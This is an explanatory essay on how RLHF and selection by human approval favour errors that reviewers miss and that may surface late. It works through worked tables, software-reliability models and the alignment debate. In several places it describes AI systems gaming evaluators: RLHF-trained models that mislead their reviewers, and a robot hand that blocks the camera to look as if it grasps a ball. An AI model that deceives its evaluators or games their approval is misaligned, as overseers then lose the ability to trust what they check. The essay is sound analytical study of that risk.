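# Why optimizing against human evaluators selects for errors that surface late

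## What does it mean to optimize against human evaluators?

AI developers often improve a system by asking people to judge its outputs. An evaluator reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code, usually with limited time and information. The evaluator's judgment determines whether anyone uses the output, and often whether the system learns to produce more like it. Researchers have warned that, as a side effect, errors evaluators notice become rare, while errors they miss persist or are even rewarded. If the missed errors also take longer to surface, the errors left in finished work will be discovered late.

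Ordinary software, written and reviewed by people, shows how an error can get past a check. Pytest, a tool for testing Python code, has to recognise folders of installed packages so that it does not run the tests inside them. In mid-2024 a contributor changed Pytest to recognise these folders by looking for a standard marker file. The change passed its tests and a review, and the maintainers merged it into the program. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) reconstruct what happened next in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* By day 23, users of the package manager conda had reported widespread breakage. Conda did not create the marker file, so Pytest was collecting test files from installed packages. A second change fixed the fault on day 25. In their note on the fix, *explicitly detect conda envs* (2024), the maintainers wrote that the old code had recognised conda only by accident, because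 it checked for too many files. That may be why nobody thought of conda during the review.

An *escaped error* is an error that passes review and remains in accepted work. Its *error latency* is the time between the work's acceptance and the error's discovery, about 23 days in this case. Patel and colleagues collected 212 such pairs of a change and its later repair, with a median gap of 88 days and a maximum of 1,215. In 129 of the pairs, the error seems to have produced a wrong result without any error message. These figures do not give the delay of a typical error, since the collection contains only errors that somebody found and fixed.

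Discovery of an error can also lag well behind the first sign of trouble. *How a single ChatGPT mistake cost us $10,000+* describes a bug that Asim Shrestha's start-up copied from code written by ChatGPT. Each running copy of the server gave every new subscriber the same identifier instead of generating a new one, so it could sign up only one customer. Up to forty copies ran at once, and the founders released new versions 10 to 20 times a day, which restarted the copies with new identifiers. As a result, the sign-up page worked whenever the founders tested it in working hours. At night the releases stopped, customers used up the available identifiers, and everybody after them saw a loading symbol that never went away. Complaints arrived on the first night, but the founders needed five days to find the line responsible, and those five days are the latency.

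### Selection and training

Human approval can shape AI work without any change to the AI system. In *selection*, people keep the outputs they approve and discard the rest. Programmers do this when they decide whether to merge a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 65.0% of the repairs that AI coding agents proposed. But a merge is weak evidence of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined agents' repairs after merging and found that higher acceptance did not consistently go with better code, although it measured quality with an automatic scan for suspect patterns and did not test whether the repairs worked. Software can also do the selecting. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates several candidates and returns the one an automatic scorer rates highest.

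*Training* changes the system that produces the outputs. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues developed in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) for agents that act in an environment. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and their work on summaries of Reddit posts shows the steps plainly:

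1. *Collect judgments.* For each post the researchers gathered summaries from several sources, including the current model, and showed them to evaluators in pairs. The evaluator picked the better one.
2. *Fit a reward model.* A second model learned to give each summary a score, so that the gap between two scores predicted which summary an evaluator would pick. The gap stands for the logarithm of the odds: if summary A scores 1.1 higher than summary B, the model predicts odds of about three to one in favour of A.
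3. *Update the policy.* The policy is the model that writes the summaries. Reinforcement learning adjusted it to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

In the last step, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They then maximize the average score minus β × KL, where KL measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has shifted and β sets how heavily that shift is penalized. In production, they usually repeat the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a continuing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward model.

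People see only a sample of what the model writes during training, and the reward model scores the rest. If evaluators regularly overlook a certain kind of invented detail in summaries, their comparisons won't penalize it, and the reward model can't learn from them to penalize it either. The comparisons may even favour such details if they make the summaries read better.

When engineers say that they optimize a model against a score, they mean that the score is the target. The phrase doesn't imply that the model opposes its evaluators or intends to fool them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this point for selection, weight training and prompt revision. The optimizer need not represent the evaluator's weakness. If a procedure repeatedly selects outputs with high scores, and some of those scores are mistaken, the wrongly scored outputs will make up a growing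 share of what it keeps.

Human judgment is now one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF alongside training for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and training for open-ended tasks, where an AI grader scores a response against a written list of criteria. A model may go through more than one kind of training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, began with rewards from automatic checks and used preference-based training in the final stages to improve its language. Automatic checks also miss errors, because a test suite covers only some of what a program must do, and the Pytest change had likewise passed its tests.

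### Correct, approved and highly scored

In RLHF, being correct, looking correct to a person, and scoring well with the reward model are three separate properties of an output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong, et al., 2024) distinguishes them more carefully than most papers do.

*Correctness* is the standard that the developers care about. For programming problems, Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test in a full suite, which people had written without a time limit and which averaged 34 tests per problem. For questions about a long text, the correct answer was the one that a group of three to five untimed readers had settled on. This standard is still an approximation, since a test suite can miss a fault that another test would expose, so we can only expect it to be stricter than the check under study.

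The *evaluator's judgment* is what a person concludes under working conditions. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators ten minutes for each program and three for each question. The evaluators could write and run tests, but some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator tried.

The *proxy reward* is the automatic score used in training because asking a person every time would cost too much. A reward model usually supplies it. For the programming problems, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the suite, because their evaluators had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study. Such a proxy has the same blind spots as the evaluators, and a learned reward model can add errors that no evaluator would make. A model that exploits only those added errors produces work that people can see is bad. The problem is harder when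 the proxy and the evaluator are wrong about the same outputs.

Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 outputs, and a stricter check later establishes which were right. We can measure the gap between judgment and correctness by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with the results of that check.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

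The evaluator approved 66 of the 100 outputs, so the approval rate is 66%. The correctness rate is 60%. The *false-approval rate*, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepted as right. Here it is 12 out of 40, or 30%. It is easy to confuse with the share of approved outputs that are wrong, which is 12 out of 66, or about 18%. That share depends on how many wrong outputs came in for review, while the false-approval rate measures only how often the evaluator approves the wrong ones.

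Now suppose the developers train the model further and the evaluator reviews another 100 outputs. Again 60 are correct and the evaluator approves 54 of them, but this time the evaluator also approves 20 of the 40 wrong outputs. Approval has risen from 66% to 74% and the false-approval rate from 30% to 50%, while correctness has stayed at 60%. A developer who tracks only approval will record an eight-point improvement. Wen and colleagues report a similar pattern from a real experiment, though critics dispute it.

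The false-approval rate could rise after training just because a model that has learned to solve the easy problems fails only on hard ones, where evaluators may struggle anyway. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the rates before and after training only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

The false-approval rate depends on the *detectability* of each error, which is the probability that an evaluator notices it during review. If each wrong output in the table contains one error, and the evaluator rejects an output exactly when they notice an error in it, then average detectability is 28 out of 40, or 70%, and the false-approval rate is the remaining 30%. Detectability varies widely between errors. A program that crashes on its first run has a detectability close to 1, while one that fails only when two users save a file in the same second may have a detectability close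 to 0. Detectability also depends on who the evaluator is and how much time they have. An error hidden from someone who reads for ten minutes may be obvious to a specialist with a free afternoon. Calling an error hidden does not imply that anyone meant to hide it.

### The argument

With these terms the claim takes three premises and a conclusion.

1. Review removes errors in proportion to their detectability.
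2. Training moves outputs toward whatever evaluators approve, correct or not.
3. Errors that evaluators tend to miss also tend to take longer to surface in use.
4. Therefore the errors that survive in optimized work have, on average, a longer latency than the errors the work would have contained without that optimization.

The premise about review follows almost directly from arithmetic. If reviewers catch one kind of error 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time, the second kind is nine times as likely to get through. Its share of the errors therefore rises after review, even though review creates no errors. The premise about training is a stronger claim, that a model trained on approvals may start to produce hidden errors more often.

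*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do the research that is supposed to make later AI systems safe. It argues that because training optimizes these agents for human approval, their mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. No agent has to be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a goal of its own, for this to happen. Human researchers also write for the approval of reviewers, and the paper claims that AI agents differ from them in degree. It supports these claims with argument rather than measurement. It says less about when errors surface. In most fields, later research or the behaviour of real systems often reveals a missed mistake, but in safety research a misaligned system might already be in use by then. This explains how errors surface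 and why a delay could be harmful, but it does not establish that the errors hardest to catch are also the slowest to appear.

The premises about review and training can both hold while the one about latency fails. Shrestha's identifier bug was very hard to detect for the founders, who tested by day, yet customers ran into it within hours of the launch. If the first week of real use exercises exactly the conditions that reviewers skipped, hidden errors will surface quickly, however strongly approval has selected for them. Errors that are easy to detect can also surface late. Any reader would notice a misspelt heading, but one in a chapter nobody opens may stay there for years. Where cases like these are common, optimizing against evaluators leaves errors that are harder to see at review but no slower to surface. How strongly detectability and latency are related depends on how closely the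 evaluator's check resembles the way people then use the work, and on how soon that use reaches the conditions the check left out.

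## Which errors remain when people select work by approval?

If reviewers only select among outputs, and the producer, whether a person or an AI system, keeps working to the same standard, any change in the errors comes from the reviewing alone. We can call this case pure filtering, and we can work out most of its effects with arithmetic.

Let q be the number of errors of one type and d their detectability, the share of them that one reviewer catches. That reviewer misses a share 1 − d. A second reviewer who works independently misses the same share of the remainder, so q(1 − d)^k errors are left after k independent reviews. This formula does not include latency, so review changes the average latency of the remaining errors only if the errors reviewers notice would, on average, have surfaced earlier or later than the ones they miss.

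The table tracks 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain one error each. The figures are invented. Review does not change how long any single error takes to surface.

| Type of error | Detectability | Mean latency | Before review | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.9 | 2 days | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Subtle | 0.5 | 30 days | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Hidden | 0.05 | 300 days | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
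| All errors | | | 100 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
| Mean latency of all errors | | | 40.2 days | 108.6 days | 171.3 days |

The first review removes 69.5 errors, of which 54 are obvious and only 0.5 are hidden. The remaining errors have a mean latency of (6 × 2 + 15 × 30 + 9.5 × 300) / 30.5, or 108.6 days. Hidden errors rise from 10% of the total at the start to 31% after one review and 53% after two, although their number falls slightly.

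Review improves the accepted work, even though the remaining errors take longer to surface. The reviewers discard 69.5 outputs in the first round, and 3.3% of the 930.5 they keep contain an error, down from 10% before review. The total time that errors spend undiscovered in accepted work also falls, from 4,020 error-days to 3,312 after one review and 2,934 after two. Over the two reviews, this total falls by only 27% while the number of errors falls by 83%, because the reviewers mostly remove errors that users would have found within days anyway.

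People who judge the work by early complaints will therefore overestimate what review has done. If errors of each type surface at a constant rate, users would discover about 65 errors in the first week without review and about 9 after one review. But the number still undiscovered after 90 days would fall only from 8.9 to 7.8.

The second review in the table probably catches more errors than a real one would, because real reviewers share blind spots. If the second reviewer notices exactly what the first one noticed, the second review removes nothing. A milder version of the problem arises when errors of the same type vary in detectability. Half of the subtle errors might have a detectability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, which still averages 0.5. The first reviewer removes 15 of the 30, as before, but 13.5 of the 15 remaining are from the difficult half. A second reviewer catches only 2.7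 of those 15, compared with 7.5 in the table.

### The condition for a longer latency

In the example, latency rises because the invented figures make the least detectable errors the slowest to surface. To see what happens in general, write L for the latency of an error and s for its chance of passing review, so that s = 1 − d. Let E stand for the average over all the errors that the producer made. Before review, mean latency is E[L]. Review leaves each error in place with probability s, so the mean latency of the survivors is E[sL] / E[s]. The shift is the difference between the two:

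E[sL] / E[s] − E[L] = (E[sL] − E[s]E[L]) / E[s] = Cov(L, s) / E[s]

The covariance, Cov(L, s), is positive when errors that are more likely to pass also tend to have longer latency. E[s] is the share of errors that pass. In the example, E[s] is 0.305 and E[sL] is 33.12, so the covariance is 33.12 − 0.305 × 40.2, or 20.86. Dividing by 0.305 gives a shift of 68.4 days, from 40.2 to 108.6. For k independent reviews, the same formula holds with s^k in place of s.

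Stricter review therefore does not by itself raise the mean latency of the errors that remain. If reviewers halve every type of error's chance of passing, the covariance and E[s] both halve, so half as many errors remain and their mean latency does not change. The shift depends entirely on how unevenly quick and slow errors pass review.

Mean latency can also fall after review. For example, reviewers might check a program on their own machines without access to the databases that customers will connect it to. If the obvious errors are the same as before, but all the subtle and hidden ones are connection failures that customers run into within a day, mean latency falls from 1.6 days before review to 1.2 days after it. If only the ten hidden errors are connection failures and the subtle ones still take 30 days to surface, mean latency rises from 10.3 days to 15.5. A few hidden errors that surface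 quickly therefore don't refute the claim about latency unless they outweigh all the other errors in the average.

### Why the same faults might escape testing and surface late

Software engineers call an error in a program a *fault*, and the wrong behaviour it causes a *failure*. A fault causes a failure only when the program receives an input that activates it. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, describe each fault by a rate λ, the chance per unit of time that ordinary use hits such an input. The probability that a fault stays undiscovered after time t in use is then e^(−λt), and the average wait for its first failure is 1/λ.

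Suppose a tester runs the program for a time τ, with the same mix of inputs that customers will use. The fault's detectability is the probability that this test catches it, 1 − e^(−λτ). A fault that causes a failure once a day on average has a 63% chance of showing up in a one-day test, and if it gets through, customers will typically meet it after another day. A fault that causes a failure once in a hundred days has a 1% chance of showing up in the same test, and customers will typically meet it after about a hundred days. Faults with lower rates are both more likely to pass the test and slower to surface, so the covariance must be positive unless all the faults have the same rate.

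The figures in the table above roughly fit this pattern. A test would have to simulate about 5 days of use to catch 90% of the obvious errors, about 21 days to catch half of the subtle ones, and about 15 days to catch 5% of the hidden ones.

Bishop and Bloomfield use the same reasoning to find which faults cause the most failures after a program has run for some time. They assume that the mix of inputs stays stable, engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and no fix affects the other faults. A fault that causes failures at rate λ then has probability e^(−λt) of remaining at time t, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is greatest when λ = 1/t, because faults with much higher rates have mostly been fixed by then and faults with much lower rates rarely cause failures. After 100 days of use, the faults that contribute most are those that take about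 100 days to appear.

After a program has been in use for time t, no single fault can contribute more than 1/(et) failures per unit of time, where e is about 2.718, so N faults can contribute at most N/(et). A program released with 100 faults should therefore fail no more than once every 27 days on average after 1,000 days of use. Bishop and Bloomfield checked this bound against three versions of a program from an earlier research project, with 31 distinct faults between them. Testers had run the versions side by side on random inputs and corrected a fault whenever the results disagreed, so a wrong answer counted even if it came with no error message. Most of the times between failures were longer than the theoretical minimum. However, the inputs came from a known and stable distribution, the condition most favourable to the theory.

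The idea that some software faults cause failures more often than others was once controversial. One of the earliest models assumed that every fix lowers a program's failure rate by the same amount. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, object that an engineer who has fixed a fault doesn't know whether it was large or small. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, replaced the assumption with a model in which the faults that contribute most to the failure rate tend to surface first. Engineers therefore fix those first, and each later fix tends to lower the rate by less.

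Once the faults that often cause failures are gone, discoveries slow down. Someone who wrongly assumes that all faults cause failures equally often will take this to mean that few faults remain. Littlewood and Sofer found that an older model was too optimistic on almost every data set they analysed. For one system, its estimates from the 25th failure onwards implied that no faults were left, but the program kept failing. This is weaker evidence for unequal faults than it seems, because Littlewood and Sofer attributed much of the error to the statistical method used to fit the model. Their own version predicted better while keeping nearly the same assumption that every fix reduces the failure rate equally.

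Evidence from software in use is scarcer, because most fault records omit how much people used the program. *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, cites a 1984 paper by Adams as one of the few exceptions. IBM had usage figures because it charged customers by machine usage. Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them, since installing a fix takes effort and can introduce new errors. Most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of faults that often caused failures, which users found early in a program's service life. For most faults found after some hundreds of months of accumulated use, the typical customer would do better to wait until the fault caused a problem before installing the fix. This fits Littlewood's model well, although the data set is tiny, according to the same post.

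These studies show that faults differ in how often they cause failures, and that use exposes the most frequent ones first. They provide much less evidence about human reviewers, who often read a program without running it. A careful reader may spot a fault on a line that runs once in ten years and overlook one that affects every run, because detecting a fault by reading depends on how the code looks, which may be unrelated to how often customers run it. The positive covariance between a fault's detectability and its failure rate is therefore close to guaranteed for a test that imitates use, but only plausible for a review by reading.

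Wrong results without an error message give a better reason to expect that errors missed in human review will surface late, because they are hard for reviewers to notice and also hard for customers to notice once the program is in use. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a related case, in which engineers have to see m failures before they can diagnose a fault. The fault is then expected to stay in the program m times as long, and their bound on the failure rate also grows m-fold. By the same logic, if a spreadsheet formula gives a wrong total once a week and users notice one wrong total in fifty, the error will last about a year. The defects that Patel and colleagues collected fit this description, since most were silent and many were months old when repaired. But these were all defects that had escaped review, so we can't tell from them whether the ones that reviewers caught would have surfaced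 sooner.

### When customers meet the faults that checks missed

The mix of inputs in ordinary use changes over the years. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large IBM operating system for two years after its release and classified 2,770 customer-reported faults. For each report they identified the *trigger*, the circumstance that turned a dormant fault into a failure, such as heavy load or an unusual combination of commands. From the trigger they inferred which check should have caught the fault: review of the design and code, testing of individual functions, or testing of the whole system. They assigned about a quarter of the faults to system testing and the rest to the other two checks.

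| What exposed the fault | Check that should have caught it | When customers met it |
|---|---|---|
| Running applications from the previous system | Review | Very soon |
| Relying on the documentation | Review | Very soon |
| Working with other products of the same generation | Review | Peak after almost a year |
| Following a simple path through the code | Function test | Early in the first year |
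| Following a complex path through the code | Function test | After about six months |
| Entering unusual or invalid parameters | Function test | Mostly in the second year |
| Starting or restarting the system | System test | Immediately |
| Running it near the limits of its capacity | System test | Second year |
| Attaching unusual hardware | System test | Well into the second year |

The entries for function tests fit the claim about latency best, because the cases that testers are likely to skip seem to be the ones that customers reach late. Testers are more likely to try a simple path than a complex one, and customers also reached the simple paths first. Faults that a single ordinary command would expose were much more likely to surface in the first year, while those that needed unusual combinations of parameters tended to surface in the second.

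The evidence on review is mixed. Faults that reviewers missed reached customers in the greatest numbers about a year after release, which suggests a long latency. But reviewers also missed incompatibilities with old applications, which customers notice as soon as they try to move an application to the new system. Faults that appear only when several users need the same resource at once are notoriously hard to spot by reading code, and they also peaked early.

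The number of customers is a likely explanation for the early peak. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 days of use will take one customer almost three years to find, on average, but 1,000 customers who use the program daily will encounter it within about a day. If having more users speeds up the discovery of every fault equally, all latencies shrink by the same factor, so the covariance keeps its sign but the delay may become too short to matter. The number of customers also makes the peak at one year harder to interpret, because this product gained many customers soon after its release, and more customers produce more reports whatever the latency of the faults.

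Other faults surfaced late mostly because customers' use of the system changed, rather than because the faults were rare. Chillarege and Bassin suggest that customers bought most of their new hardware in the second year and did not push the system to its limits until then. Such a fault stays dormant until conditions change, and may then cause a failure within hours. Bishop and Bloomfield account for these changes by dividing use into separate modes. When customers first enter a mode, the program's earlier record is no evidence of its reliability there, and the failure rate jumps. First deployment is also such a change, so an error that reviewers could not have seen without the customer's equipment will surface at once if the customer already has that equipment, and years later if the customer has yet to buy it.

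Chillarege and Bassin didn't measure how likely a reviewer was to notice each fault, and nobody can observe when the faults that reviewers removed would have surfaced. This makes the covariance difficult to calculate from ordinary records. A more direct test would be to give reviewers old versions of programs that went into use without review, choose reviewers who don't know the programs' history, and compare what they catch with the time each fault took to surface. This test would still leave out the faults that nobody has found yet.

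### Errors that never surface

Bishop and Bloomfield note that their bound doesn't show when a fault will appear, or whether it ever will. This is a problem for any claim about average latency, because if the ten hidden errors in the earlier example never surface, they have no latency and the true mean is undefined. Records will then include only the obvious and subtle errors, whose mean latency rises from 11.3 days before review to 22.0 days after it. The records won't show that the share of errors nobody will ever discover grows from 10% to 31%.

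A median works better, because it requires only that half the errors eventually surface. If every error takes exactly the latency given for its type, the median rises from 2 days without review to 30 days after one review and 300 days after two. But if the hidden errors never surface, the median also fails after the second review, because hidden errors then make up more than half of those remaining. The most useful figure left is the share of errors still undiscovered on a given date. Estimating it requires a stricter check on a sample of the accepted work.

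An error may never surface because it has no effect or because nobody checks for it. A fault that no input activates does no harm, and many of the slow faults in Adams's data were close to that. A wrong figure in a report may do harm on the first day, when somebody relies on it, and never be found because nobody repeats the calculation. In the software models, a long latency usually means that the damage also comes late or rarely, but in written work and research, people can act on an error for years before anyone finds it.

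### How filtering can look like a change in the producer

The same arithmetic applies to mortality. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) constructed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors at each later age are more robust on average than the original population. Standard methods ignore this and, among other mistakes, underestimate how fast individuals age.

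Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give a version with only two groups. The first, which makes up 80% of the population at the start, faces a constant risk of death, or *hazard*, of 0.06 per unit of time. The second faces a constant hazard of 0.01, so the overall hazard starts at 0.05. By time 50 the first group has shrunk to about a quarter of the survivors and the overall hazard has dropped to 0.022. By time 75 it is 0.014, although nobody's own risk has changed. If we replace the people with errors and death with discovery, the errors surface more and more slowly, although none has become harder to find.

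Vaupel and Yashin point out that observers easily draw the wrong conclusion from such a decline. Oil companies have had to drill further and further for each barrel they discover because the easiest fields were found first, but an observer might think geologists are losing their skill. Successive reviews in the worked example show the same decline. The first reviewer catches 69.5% of the errors, the second catches 43.9% of what is left, and a third would catch 27.7% of the remainder. All three are equally good, but a manager could easily conclude that the third was careless.

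The benefit of review can also seem to wear off. Vaupel and Yashin describe a randomized trial of a treatment that helps only frail patients. Both groups come to consist mostly of robust people, so the difference in their death rates shrinks towards zero even though the treatment works as well as ever. In the worked example, 86% fewer errors surface in reviewed outputs than in unreviewed ones in the first week. Six months after acceptance, with the same constant rates, only about 10% fewer surface per day.

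So a rise in latency, or a fall in the rate at which reviewers catch errors, doesn't by itself show that an AI system has started to make errors that are harder to see. Someone who suspects that training has changed the system should count the hidden errors in everything it produces, before reviewers discard anything. Counting them only in accepted work can mislead, because discarding other faulty outputs makes hidden errors a larger share of what remains. In the example, the number of hidden errors per 1,000 accepted outputs rises from 10.0 to 10.2 after the first review, although the producer has not changed. Filtering can't add hidden errors to the original 1,000 outputs, so if a stricter check finds 10 in one batch before training and reliably finds 15 in comparable batches afterward, the system itself has changed.

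## What does training add to selection?

Unlike filtering, training can make a model produce hidden errors more often. The probabilities of the model's possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when training makes some answers rarer, others must become more common. Most of that increase will go to correct answers if the model can do the task, and to wrong answers that evaluators approve if it can't.

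### How training redistributes probability

The usual RLHF objective, the average score minus the penalty β × KL, has an exact solution. Assume for now that the reward model has learned the evaluators' judgments perfectly, so that an output's score is the probability that an evaluator approves it. The best possible model is then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(a(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where

- x is the prompt and y is one possible output;
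- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model answers x with y, and π(y | x) is the same probability after training;
- a(x, y) is the approval, the probability that an evaluator approves y as an answer to x;
- β is the weight of the penalty, so a small β means strong optimization pressure;
- Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(a(x, y) / β) over all outputs, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

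Training multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its approval. The exponential comes from the KL penalty. Moving a little probability towards an output gains that output's approval, but adds a penalty of β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has already grown. At the optimum, no such move improves the total, so approval minus this penalty is the same for every output. Solving for the new probability gives the exponential factor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call this reweighting an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large β means strong optimization.

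The table applies the formula to two invented programming tasks, a routine one that the model usually gets right and a hard one that it almost always gets wrong. In both, β = 0.2 and evaluators approve 95% of correct answers, 90% of answers with a hidden error and 10% of answers with an obvious error.

| | Approval | exp(a/β) | Routine task, before | Routine task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
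|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 115.6 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Obvious error | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Hidden error | 0.90 | 90.0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| False-approval rate | | | 30% | 86% | 26% | 85% |

For the hard task, the formula gives correct answers a weight of 0.02 × 115.6 = 2.31, obvious errors a weight of 0.78 × 1.65 = 1.29, and hidden errors a weight of 0.20 × 90.0 = 18.00. These weights add up to Z = 21.60, so hidden errors have 18.00 / 21.60 = 0.83 of the total weight.

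The false-approval rate rises steeply on both tasks, because training removes almost all the obvious errors and most of the remaining errors are hidden. The rate alone doesn't show that training does much more damage on the hard task. Hidden errors multiply mainly when the model can't produce correct answers. On the routine task, training cut total errors from 400 to 120 per 1,000 answers, and hidden errors rose only from 100 to 114. On the hard task, total errors fell only from 980 to 893, while hidden errors more than quadrupled, from 200 to 833.

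On both tasks, training multiplies the probability of correct answers by a larger factor than that of hidden errors. This hardly matters on the hard task, because the model started with ten hidden errors for every correct answer. A type of output gains probability only if its approval exceeds β × log Z, an average approval weighted towards the outputs with the highest approval. This threshold is 0.87 for the routine task and 0.61 for the hard one. Training can reduce hidden errors in a model that already does the task well, even if the evaluator misses nine in ten of them. If the starting model were right 90% of the time, with 5% of each kind of error, the threshold would be 0.94, and hidden errors would fall from 5% to about 4%.

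Filtering alone could not produce the result on the hard task, where training raised the number of drafts containing a hidden error from 200 to 833 in every 1,000. Out of 1,000 drafts from the starting model, reviewers would approve 277, including 180 of the 200 with a hidden error. If they sent back every rejected draft for another attempt until they approved one, about 650 of every 1,000 accepted answers would contain a hidden error. Repeated attempts can therefore fill accepted work with hidden errors even when the model stays the same, but they would not change the rate of hidden errors in its drafts.

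If obvious errors take 2 days to surface and hidden ones 300, as in the earlier filtering example, training on the hard task raises the mean latency of errors from 63 days to 280. It also quadruples the total time that errors spend undiscovered, from about 62,000 error-days per 1,000 answers to 250,000, whereas filtering reduced that total. On the routine task, training raises the total by only 12%. These figures assume that hidden errors are slow to surface, which does not follow from the formula.

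### How the result depends on small differences in approval

Stronger optimization can reduce hidden errors. With β = 0.01 instead of 0.2, the five-point lead of correct answers becomes a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and 94% of the answers to the hard task are correct. Developers can't count on this, because it requires the score to rank correct answers above hidden errors on every prompt. If evaluators approved both at the same rate, there would be ten hidden errors for every correct answer on the hard task however hard the developers optimized. If they approved hidden errors slightly more often than correct answers, at 97%, strong optimization would favour the errors even on the routine task, where they would make up 55% of answers at β = 0.01. Evaluators might do this if the wrong answer were shorter or sounded more certain than the right one.

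The formula also leaves out two features of real training. It can only rescale what the starting model already does, so an output with zero probability stays at zero, and one with a tiny probability may never occur in training for an evaluator to reward. It also treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned from visible errors may carry over to hidden ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what a model does on the hard task, and researchers have tried to find out by examining the tactics of trained models.

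### How the argument developed

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a wider problem, in which society gets better at achieving whatever it can measure. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure easily over short periods. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try several strategies and keep the one that works. Trial and error is harder to apply to helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can soon observe whether he decided well. Christiano argued that measurable proxies would gradually diverge from the goals they stood for. For example, a police force that optimizes for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security could end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

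Christiano expected people to notice many of these problems at first and correct the measures. He thought the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to work out by reasoning, so they too would come to depend on trial and error against something measurable. In the comments below the post, he discussed an AI system that takes whatever actions should lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He thought the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that recognizing the problem would require understanding facts beyond human comprehension. But his median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that such in-between situations were unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage.

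Institutions pursued measurable goals long before machine learning, so the argument needs a reason to expect AI to make things worse. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies that reason as the premise that easy-to-measure goals have a larger advantage over hard-to-measure ones when machine-learning models do the optimizing than when people and institutions do. The critic doubted that the resulting scenario was likely enough to worry about, but didn't claim that any single objection was decisive. In the worked example, the corresponding premise is that a model can learn to produce wrong answers that evaluators approve more easily than it can learn the task.

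John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, applied the idea directly to RLHF. He imagined a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop the program from reporting its problems, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have the same trouble. Over time the product probably gets worse, because hidden faults don't get fixed. Wentworth argued that RLHF would likewise fix some problems in the short term but make the rest far less visible, and for this reason he called it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods.

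Wentworth wrote that people systematically overlook some mistakes, and that training on their feedback selects for those mistakes even in a weak model. His example, from early research on human feedback, was a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. He also considered the objection that real organizations constantly reward people for hiding problems and have survived. He answered that problems do get hidden, often until after a disaster, and that humanity has survived because twentieth-century organizations lacked the means to destroy it.

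The executive's developers could either repair faults or silence the messages, and the analogy assumes that silencing was easier. If most of the faults had been quick to repair, the same payments would have produced a better program, much as training improved results on the routine task. Wentworth also discussed problems that take a long time to appear, such as those caused by leaded petrol, but as a separate reason why trial and error fails. His argument supports the premise that training favours hidden errors, but it doesn't establish that those errors are slow to surface.

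Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the post divided the future into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. He wrote that RLHF partly helps to fix problems and partly helps to hide them, so its value is a matter of degree. He pictured a scale of how well trial and error works, with a threshold above which humanity survives. In his view, research on RLHF moves us up the scale, but it would eventually stop helping if the threshold were too high. Ngo tended to think that the threshold lay within the range where RLHF helps, if developers did not overuse it.

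Wentworth answered that companies already have reasons to fix the problems that customers and engineers notice, often by collecting examples and training the model not to repeat them. If that process is enough, he argued, humanity probably survives without any alignment researcher working on RLHF, and if it isn't, better RLHF won't help. He added that this was not his main reason, which was that he thought relying on trial and error to align very capable AI would fail with a probability close to 1. Ngo replied that there are cases in between, where RLHF works only because researchers developed it in advance, or where it fails but researchers learn from early failures how to build something better. Wentworth considered such cases too rare to matter.

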